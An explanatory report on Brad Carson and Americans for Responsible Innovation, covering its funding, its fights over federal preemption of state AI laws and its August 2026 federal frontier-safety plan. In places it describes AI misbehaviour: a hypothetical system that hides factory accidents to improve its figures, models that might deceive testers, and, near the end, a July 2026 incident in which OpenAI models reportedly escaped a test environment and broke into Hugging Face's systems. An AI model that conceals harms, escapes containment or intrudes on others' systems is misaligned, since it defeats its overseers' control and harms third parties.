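# Brad Carson and Americans for Responsible Innovation's push for AI safety rules

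## Brad Carson, ARI and their view of AI risk

Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and a former Pentagon official who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for rules on artificial intelligence. He founded ARI with the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend in late 2023, while still president of the University of Tulsa, and has run it full time since leaving the university in May 2025. On November 13, 2026, Politico reported that he was likely to run for president. Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) quoted Politico's explanation that AI safety advocates felt emboldened after midterm elections in which many Democrats won on "data center backlash and big tech skepticism."

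ARI aims most of its campaign at Congress. It wants federal law to put safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the meantime, it defends state AI laws against federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It also supports export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### Carson's career

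Carson represented eastern Oklahoma's 2nd District in the House from 2001 to 2005. He won the seat as a moderate with just under 55 percent of the vote and kept it two years later with 74 percent, according to Roll Call's January 2026 profile, *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*. In 2004 he gave up the seat to run for the Senate and lost to the Republican Tom Coburn with 41 percent of the vote, seven points more than John Kerry, the Democratic presidential nominee, won in the state. Afterwards he argued in an essay for The New Republic that the culture war was a real conflict about modernity, not just a quarrel over particular bills. He still thinks his party lacks a message for much of the country.

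Carson, a member of the Cherokee Nation, next served in government as the 20th General Counsel of the Army, its chief legal officer, and then as its 31st Under Secretary, according to the U.S. Army. The entry *Brad Carson* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates those jobs to 2012–2014 and 2014–2015. It also lists him as acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness in 2015 and 2016, when he began changing how the Pentagon manages its military and civilian staff. He had earlier served in weapons intelligence in Iraq in 2008 and 2009 and earned a Bronze Star. He later taught at the University of Virginia and became president of the University of Tulsa in July 2021.

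As an advocate, Carson draws most on his experience in Congress and the Pentagon. He told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues," and that he therefore treats their staff as a very important audience. He testified before the Senate in March 2026. His defense jobs give him standing on military uses of AI. In *Brad Carson on the Future of Frontier AI*, an interview with the podcast The Digital Executive, he drew on his time as acting Under Secretary to explain why AI is both powerful and potentially dangerous. Second Front's podcast *Brad Carson, President of Americans for Responsible Innovation* (January 13, 2026) covered national security and public trust. His background is also useful against opponents who say that regulation will hand China the lead, because a former Under Secretary of the Army is hard to portray as indifferent to American power.

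Leading the University of Tulsa influenced Carson's views. Under him, the university brought back undergraduate degrees in philosophy, religion and music. He expects machines to displace much vocational work soon and thinks questions about what makes a good life will then matter more.

### How ARI works and who pays for it

ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without naming its donors. It has a sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), which is a 501(c)(3): gifts to it can be tax-deductible, and the law restricts its lobbying and political activity. The Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* sets out the division of labor. ARI does the lobbying and political work, and CRI does policy research and teaches policymakers about AI. (Roll Call calls CRI the "advocacy affiliate,"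 which has it the wrong way round.)

ARI also has a small political action committee, and Gastfriend signed the June 2026 report that ARI PAC (2026) filed with the Federal Election Commission. In 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded a separate and larger electoral venture, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. It has affiliated super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

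ARI's founders launched it publicly on March 6, 2024, with plans to address both near and distant dangers. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) named three areas of work: current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security; and "emerging risks," meaning threats that have only begun to appear and may develop unpredictably as AI improves.

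The data site Siviq reproduces both organizations' tax returns for 2024, which was ARI's first full year. CRI was formed during that year, so its return covers only part of it.

| 2024 tax return | ARI | CRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Expenses | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Pledges and grants not yet received | $3,100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Employees | 8 | 0 |
| Largest expense | Pay and benefits, $1,353,285 | Grant to the Aspen Institute, $935,000 |

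ARI had spent only $23,064 in 2023. Its 2024 surplus of $2.65 million consisted of promised donations, and without the money that donors had restricted, its net assets at the end of the year were $30,427. Carson took no pay and worked ten hours a week, according to the return, while the highest-paid employee, the lobbyist Doug Calidas, received $463,054 including benefits. CRI did little more that year than pass on a single grant. Almost everything it spent went to the Aspen Institute, a think tank, for a program the return describes as nonpartisan education for policymakers.

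ARI's return for 2024 shows $467,500 in lobbying fees to two outside firms, Navigators Global and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. In its required quarterly report to Congress for July to September 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) listed $230,000 in lobbying expenses, with Calidas and one colleague lobbying both chambers on AI governance and on the AI items in a spending bill. The only running total is a secondary count by Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, which puts ARI's lobbying at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026. That figure deserves some caution, because Legis1 lists $140,000 for Navigators Global over the whole period, while ARI's return shows $240,000 for the firm in 2024 alone.

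Since then the staff has grown more than fourfold. ARI's *Team* page listed 36 people in late November 2026, one of them a non-resident fellow. Calidas was chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Mitch Kominsky, a vice president, was technology counsel to the Republican senator John Barrasso, and Rachel Hovde, a policy director, came from the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The outside advisers, who have no say in ARI's decisions, include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who once advised OpenAI.

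ARI names some of its donors, though the law does not require it to. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists the foundations and funds Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, and the individuals include the Carsons, Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. In the launch statement, the founders had described their funders simply as individuals. ARI says on the same page as the donor list that it does not take money from for-profit corporations or non-U.S. entities. The largest gift on public record came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which recommended $3 million for ARI over two years and the same sum for CRI. At $1.5 million a year, the ARI grant would have covered 58 percent of ARI's 2024 spending.

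### Near-term harms and misaligned AI

Carson calls himself a "super user" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and uses them for research and coding. In the near term, he worries about harm to children, too little human oversight, and "cognitive off-loading," in which people hand their thinking to a machine and lose the habit of doing it themselves. His longer-term fears are misaligned AI and loss of control.

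An AI system is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from those its makers and users intended. For example, a company might tell a system to bring down a factory's accident figures, and the system might learn to hide accidents because that also lowers the figures. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down such a system, either because it resists them or because too much depends on it.

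In the January 2026 interview with Roll Call, Carson tied the two sets of worries together. He listed algorithmic bias, dangers to children, "AI psychosis" (delusions that long conversations with a chatbot may feed) and students who let a model do their work, and connected them all to the decline of democracy and of people's ability to think clearly about the future. "As the institutions become degraded, they'll be harder to use" against misaligned AI, he said. By this reasoning, a country that has let chatbots damage its public reasoning will be worse at noticing a dangerous AI system and agreeing on what to do about it.

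This is a decent reason for someone who cares only about misalignment to care about children and classrooms as well, but the two kinds of harm may still need different rules. Keeping minors away from companion chatbots doesn't help detect whether a new model deceives its testers, and requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents doesn't stop students from using AI to write their essays.

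The link is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Over-reliance on chatbots bears directly on people's ability to think. It is far harder to see how a biased hiring algorithm leaves Congress less able to deal with a dangerous model, and Carson did not explain this. He also did not say how much of the decline in American institutions comes from AI. Much of that decline predates chatbots, and his own essay on the culture war dates from the aftermath of the 2004 election.

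The argument matters more the longer dangerous systems take to arrive. If they are two or three years away, a slow loss of reasoning skill among students will hardly have affected the people in charge by then. Carson himself also says that congressional attention is scarce, so a committee that spends months on chatbots and children may have less time for frontier models.

Carson has an answer to that last point, though he offers it as a forecast rather than a defense. He expects voters' worries about jobs and children's safety to build the momentum that gets Congress to regulate AI at all. On this view, near-term harms get the public interested in AI regulation, and rules on misalignment can be passed alongside rules on those harms. This is probably a stronger case for campaigning on both at once than the argument about institutions, but it concerns political tactics.

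The two kinds of harm overlap in that addressing either requires a competent government. ARI's ten principles include "building regulatory muscle" and "upskilling government." An agency that has learned to test chatbots for harm to children already has some of the staff and habits it would need to test a model that might evade human control. The two kinds of harm also overlap when human oversight is missing. Carson counts its absence as a near-term harm, but an office whose staff can no longer overrule their software already has a small version of the loss-of-control problem.

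All this assumes that the rules will come from government. Carson and Gastfriend asked in 2024 for the United States to take a "proactive and thoughtful approach to AI governance," and their statement gives no role to voluntary promises by AI companies. Carson puts his hope in Congress, which he believes "usually does the right thing." That optimism is in tension with his warning that institutions are wearing down. The two are consistent only if there is still time to act, and another of ARI's principles is to move quickly.

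Writing rules risks regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. Avoiding capture is also on ARI's list, next to countering concentration, and the ban on corporate donations is the most concrete step toward it. The ban covers ARI and CRI but not Public First Action, which has taken money from Anthropic, a frontier developer. A donation ban also doesn't prevent a subtler form of capture, in which a rule that is expensive to follow favors the companies that can afford it, whoever lobbied for it. Any duty that ARI proposes for AI developers has to be checked in detail for this effect.

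Carson seems to believe that government can make AI safer but can't stop it from replacing human work. On safety, the launch statement confidently promises "a future where technological advancements are governed wisely." On work, he told Roll Call that machine intelligence will soon displace what people do, and went straight on to how they should live afterwards. ARI's principles contain the same split, since they include "embracing transformation" as well as regulating according to risk. The position is coherent, because a government might be able to make companies test their models and still be unable to stop the models from doing office work. But it means that Carson is asking for control over how AI is built and sold, and for much less control over how far it changes society.

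### The criticism of ARI's donors

Critics of the AI safety movement say that groups like ARI are the work of a few rich donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that public distrust of AI had been manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small circle in effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with a given sum and has long been interested in catastrophic risks from AI. The donors she names are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

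*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, describes a donor class, centered on Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, that has spent $5.9 billion, pledged another $37.8 billion and sent 99.8 percent of its political giving to Democrats. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, complained to the New York Post of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism." *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a Pixel Envy blog post that quotes Leamer's remark, called the newspaper's use of the Bull Moose report deceptive.

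ARI does have a connection to Moskovitz through grants from Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away, and that its founders and many early employees sympathized with effective altruism. Coefficient filed its grants to ARI and CRI under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CRI under global catastrophic risks.

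The rest of the charge fits ARI less well. ARI's published donor list does not include Tallinn, Buterin or Bankman-Fried, and FTX collapsed about a year before ARI existed. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, is not on Weiss-Blatt's short list of donors. The billions in the Bull Moose report are a poor measure of AI lobbying. Most of the headline sum has not yet been given away, and Semafor notes that Coefficient is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare. Coefficient's two known grants to Carson's organizations total $6 million, about 0.1 percent of the $5.9 billion.

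ARI's fundraising page, *Support Us*, says that the group's supporters come from "a variety of political and philosophical perspectives," that it takes no money from industry and that it operates independently of its funders. Outsiders can check only part of this. The public tax return withholds donors' names, and ARI introduces its own list with the word "including," so there may be others. CRI's return gives some idea of how concentrated the funding is. Of the $4.6 million CRI raised in 2024, $3.4 million was the portion of large gifts above 2 percent of its total support, a threshold the tax authorities use to judge how far a charity depends on big donors.

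ARI refuses corporate donations, but its stated rule would not stop an AI executive's money from reaching it through a foundation. Neither side discusses this gap much. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be a main channel for the new fortunes from AI companies.

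## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Since the spring of 2025, ARI has put much of its effort into defending state AI laws that others wrote. Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so the binding safety rules for frontier developers come from the states. California acted first and New York second, and the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third.

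### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law builds on an expert report he had requested, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). It applies to very few companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

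According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, those companies must publish a detailed safety framework and reports on how they tested their models, and must tell the state about critical incidents. The law addresses "catastrophic risks," meaning events that hurt more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on similar companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

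The two laws differ on deadlines and fines. The fines below come from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California's reporting deadline and New York's revenue threshold come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
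| In effect from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is less strict than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's signing memo, under which the 72 hours begin only after a determination that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes longer to investigate can report later.

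Legislators softened both bills before they became law. In California, they lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. In New York, industry lobbyists won changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

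ARI does not appear to have publicly endorsed or lobbied for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53's official sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* names Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, as a primary driver of the coalition behind the bill. Anthropic also supported it.

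ARI had also kept its distance from SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his response, which ARI's spokesman MacKenzie published in *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Legislation*, Carson asked Congress to pass a national law but neither endorsed the bill nor attacked the veto. ARI then wrote to Nancy Pelosi and other California members who had urged the veto. In the letter, which MacKenzie describes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, ARI reminded them that they had praised the bill's whistleblower protections and asked them to pass such protections federally. So in 2024 ARI treated a state bill mainly as a way to get Congress to act. It defended state law only when Congress tried to remove state rules without writing its own.

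### Carson's argument from Section 230

Carson made his fullest case against preemption on March 18, 2026, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on thirty years of Section 230. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026) gives two accounts of how Section 230 went wrong.

On the first account, Congress wrote too much into the law. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court had held that a platform that moderated its users' posts could be liable as the publisher of those posts, which punished platforms for behaving responsibly. Congress sensibly fixed that by protecting good-faith moderation, but it also added a broad immunity for everything users post, although courts could have worked out the rules case by case.

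In the second account, the courts are at fault. Before 1996, a distributor that knew about particular harmful material and did nothing could be liable for it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read Section 230 as ending that rule, so platforms kept their immunity even after someone had warned them. Later rulings extended this immunity to product design and to the algorithms that promote posts.

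Carson did not choose between these accounts, because his argument depends only on the result they share. He called Section 230 a "meta-law," a law that decides who will govern an industry but not how, and argued that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law." Congress passed Section 230 when 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not yet exist. After the industry grew rich under the law, amending it became almost impossible. Courts had no cases from which to develop rules on platform harms, and federal preemption stopped state legislatures from testing any.

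He then applied this to AI, arguing that if Congress overrides state law without replacing it, people harmed by AI systems would lose their ability to sue before federal law restores it. Judges would have no cases to decide, and the companies would have time to become powerful enough to block any later correction.

Carson argued separately that Section 230 does not cover what an AI model generates. The immunity applies to information from "another" provider, and a chatbot's maker chooses the training data, tunes the model and sets how it runs, so the output is largely the company's own. (A site that hosts its users' AI-generated posts may still be protected.) Carson thinks the text is plain, but he thought *Zeran* showed that courts may not follow plain text. He urged Congress to pass a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin that would settle the question.

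He was willing to trade state laws for "a genuine federal framework," and he offered three things that it could contain:

- Federal agencies would set liability standards by category of risk and could change them as the technology changes.
- Independent auditors would review AI systems, and companies that passed would get advantages in government purchasing and some legal protection.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance priced to the capability and risk of their systems.

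The legal protection in the audit proposal is itself a limited immunity. Carson objects to immunity that companies get for nothing.

Carson's analogy to Section 230 works well against a law that blocks state rules without setting federal ones, but less well against other kinds of preemption. Section 230 has no end date, while the main AI proposals in Congress have had one. Carson also said that preemption would stop states from applying their tort law, the ordinary law on injuries, but whether it would depends on how broadly Congress writes the text. He also left out the usual defense of Section 230, which is that it allowed American internet companies to grow. Someone who thinks that growth was worth the harm could accept Carson's whole account of Section 230 and still want the same tradeoff for AI.

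### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption in the spring of 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium into the budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," as well as rules on AI systems and automated decisions, with a few exemptions. States could not have enforced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which had become law yet.

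Forty state attorneys general objected to the proposed preemption of state AI laws in May. In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, sent a letter opposing it. MacKenzie publicized the letter in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, which included a comment from Carson. He said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a "targeted set" of state laws if a federal framework came with it, but that this proposal had "nothing to offer when it comes to federal governance."

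On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) links the defeat to the campaign by state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties. ARI was one of many opponents, and the vote was too lopsided for any one lobbying group to have decided it. In its release on the letter from 260 lawmakers, ARI did not say it had organized them, and Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* backed the same letter that day.

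Preemption returned in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new wording. On November 18, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard." JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) covered another protest by attorneys general and quoted Gastfriend, who predicted "broad-based opposition." ARI promoted a new letter from state lawmakers, this time from 43 states. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counted more than 290 lawmakers, though its party totals add up to 280.

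Congress passed the defense bill without the provision. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic in *Risk Assessment* that the push for preemption was like "a Night of the Living Dead."

### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI rules in court. It also made states whose AI laws the administration judges "onerous" ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program. According to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the order asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules.

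An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state statute. Carson campaigned against the order, as Roll Call reported, but others made most of the legal case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who has disputed each step the administration has taken. In the latest step, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on a draft policy statement. Under the draft's theory, federal law already overrides an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

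The order's clearest effect may have been in Colorado, which had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but businesses had attacked the law from the start and the state had already delayed it once.

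Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The next attempt at preemption was harder for Carson to oppose because it came with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI but could not have required a company to test a model before release, as Insurance Journal (2026) explained.

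Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange for preemption, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. On fines, at least, the draft was tougher than California's SB 53. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

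Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake." In his view, state laws now form a floor that other states can build on, and the draft would have turned it into "a federal ceiling." This seems at first to conflict with his openness a year earlier to targeted preemption alongside a federal framework. The best defense of his position is that the draft imposed new duties on the largest developers but preempted laws on the development of any model. For example, it would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

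More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made the same objection in a letter to Congress on June 16. They warned that the draft would preempt state laws on privacy, discrimination and models trained on copyrighted work or child abuse material, and that the industry would use it in court to challenge still more laws. MacKenzie quotes their charge that the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The charge was fair for privacy and copyright, but the draft did offer a federal framework for frontier safety.

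ARI's part in this fight is much easier to see than it was in 2025. ARI's *In the News* carries a report by The Hill that the group organized the letter with another nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, held a press conference with union leaders and child safety advocates, and worked with Public Citizen, Encode and others to collect thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters.

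On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not preempt generally applicable law, protections for minors or rules for those who deploy or use AI. These limits address much of the letter and weaken Carson's claim that preemption would take away ordinary tort law.

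The timing suggests that the pressure worked, and ARI applied a good share of it in Trahan's home state. But Trahan had other reasons to change course. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reported that limiting state AI laws was "toxic among many Democrats," that some of them had criticized her, and that she planned to run for a House leadership post, for which she would need Democrats' votes.

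Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) received the new bill more warmly, thanking both sponsors and welcoming a mechanism that would let the government halt a model's deployment. But it objected that AI companies would still make the first decision on whether a risky model was safe enough to release. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

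### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption point out that AI is an interstate business. A developer trains one model, sells access to it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate version for each state, so the strictest legislature can set the terms for people who never elected it. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, describes its subject as AI in "interstate and foreign commerce," which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that the country needs a single approach and that Congress must not wait. Carson accepts part of the argument for preemption. In 2024 he said SB 1047 affected "all fifty states, not just California."

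Supporters of preemption also argue that a patchwork of state laws may protect the biggest companies from competition, because a large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules and a startup can't. The American Innovators Network's *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) made this complaint on behalf of startups and added that a patchwork would weaken the United States in the global AI race. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Adam Thierer warned that state rules would burden small application developers most and could endanger open-source AI. ARI has reason to take this argument seriously, since it worries about regulatory capture itself.

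Some of the industry's objections would also apply to a federal law. NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) argued that the RAISE Act holds developers responsible for what malicious users do and forces companies to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so putting the same disclosure duties in a federal law would not resolve that objection.

Carson's reply draws mostly on history. He said in June 2026 that state lawmakers have spent two decades as "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. That record is a good reason to distrust a promise that federal rules will come later, but it does not address the burden of fifty different laws.

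Most of the cost argument does not apply to the frontier laws as written. Most of SB 53 does not apply to a startup with less than $500 million in revenue, and New York moved its bill closer to California's without action from Congress. A developer can satisfy both states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. But ARI has also defended state laws on discrimination, privacy and children, many of which apply to small firms. Thierer expects rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing to multiply fastest, and the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for those rules.

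Critics who say frontier AI laws disadvantage American companies against China have a real example. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, so the law's main duties applied to American companies but not to a leading Chinese competitor. How much this matters depends on the cost of publishing a framework and reporting incidents, which is probably low for a company with $500 million in revenue. Carson would rather protect the American lead by refusing to sell China the best chips.

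### After the 2026 midterms

On September 10, 2026, a month after publishing its plan for federal AI rules, ARI expanded its state work by launching a program to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states. This was a real change for a group that had stayed out of the fights over SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Most legislatures had finished their sessions for the year, so the program's first test will come in 2027.

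Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan moved closer to Carson's position. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption," under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one did. Carson had asked for nearly the same arrangement when he complained about a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast asked both sides who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law that required faster incident reports but imposed smaller fines than the federal one could be judged either way.

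A floor would also give the industry little of what it wants, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, as leading the industry's side as Congress considers the idea. Trump could veto any bill the industry dislikes. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Thierer thinks the new majority will prefer investigations and subpoenas to a comprehensive law. If Thierer is right, the state laws will survive because Congress is deadlocked, and Carson will not get the federal framework he has wanted since 2024.

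## Federal safety rules and chip exports to China

On August 10, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal AI law that asks for much more than California and New York do. Those states make frontier developers publish a safety framework, but their laws don't guarantee that the framework is any good. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for the frameworks and send examiners into the companies. It had asked for less in May, when it proposed security reviews as a condition of winning government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

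### The August 2026 framework

The plan covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the plan's threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, it would cover a well-funded lab that has no product to sell yet, to which most of SB 53 would not apply. The plan also covers models that a company uses only internally.

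Each developer's framework must deal with five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; hacking; AI that automates AI research; large-scale manipulation; and autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control. The developer explains how it tests for each danger, what result would make it act, and when it would tell the government. The regulator could add dangers to the list but not remove any, and no revision of the standards could lower the margin of safety.

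Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI models this on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private auditors might eventually do much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge the frameworks.

Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their research, including how much of the AI's work a human reviews. They would have to disclose any material change between reports within four business days.

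ARI gives no figures for fines and leaves open which agency would enforce these rules. It mentions the Commerce Department as one possibility and would accept several agencies sharing the work. The choice is politically awkward because the White House told Congress in March 2026 not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Using Commerce would avoid that objection, but the White House also wants industry to lead on standards, while ARI insists that the government set them.

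The plan is stricter on liability than the proposal in Carson's March Senate testimony, which would have given some legal protection to companies that passed an audit. Under the plan, passing an audit would give a developer no immunity and no presumption in its favor. State laws would remain in force, but a company could satisfy a state rule by obeying a federal one that covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

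The plan guards fairly well against regulatory capture. It exempts small firms and restricts the movement of staff between examiners and developers. But if one developer shows that a stricter safety measure works, the regulator may require it of all covered developers in the next round. A company that already spends heavily on safety, such as Anthropic, could raise its rivals' costs this way. ARI would presumably accept that, since the same process is meant to improve the standards.

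### A model that fails a safety test

Suppose a covered developer is a week from releasing a model when its testers find that the model can give a novice instructions for making a dangerous virus. That result is a threshold in the company's framework, so the company has to notify the government, hold the release and add protections. It installs a filter that blocks questions about viruses, tests the model again and declares it safe.

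Federal examiners then run their own tests, get past the filter and disagree. Under ARI's plan, the company must delay the release until the government settles the dispute. If the company goes ahead anyway, it faces penalties, and a senior official can order it to withdraw the model immediately. That order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court must see substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anyone the model hurt in the meantime could still sue under state law.

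The plan is vaguest about disputes over the filter, probably the step that would come up most often. The government makes the final decision on whether a developer has met the standards, but the plan doesn't say which official would decide or how soon. An emergency order needs strong evidence and goes quickly to a judge, yet an ordinary dispute with an examiner could delay a model for months on much weaker evidence. ARI says its support for any bill will depend on the exact wording. A deadline for the government's decision would address much of the concern about delay.

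### OpenAI's breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

ARI released the plan soon after a safety failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment where the company was running a cybersecurity test on them. Without human direction, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On July 30, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, led a letter asking President Trump to investigate the breach with help from independent auditors (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The 15 signatories called the breach a "warning shot," thanked Trump for his "proactive work," and credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently. They hoped the findings would lead to federal rules on testing models before release and on how companies use them internally.

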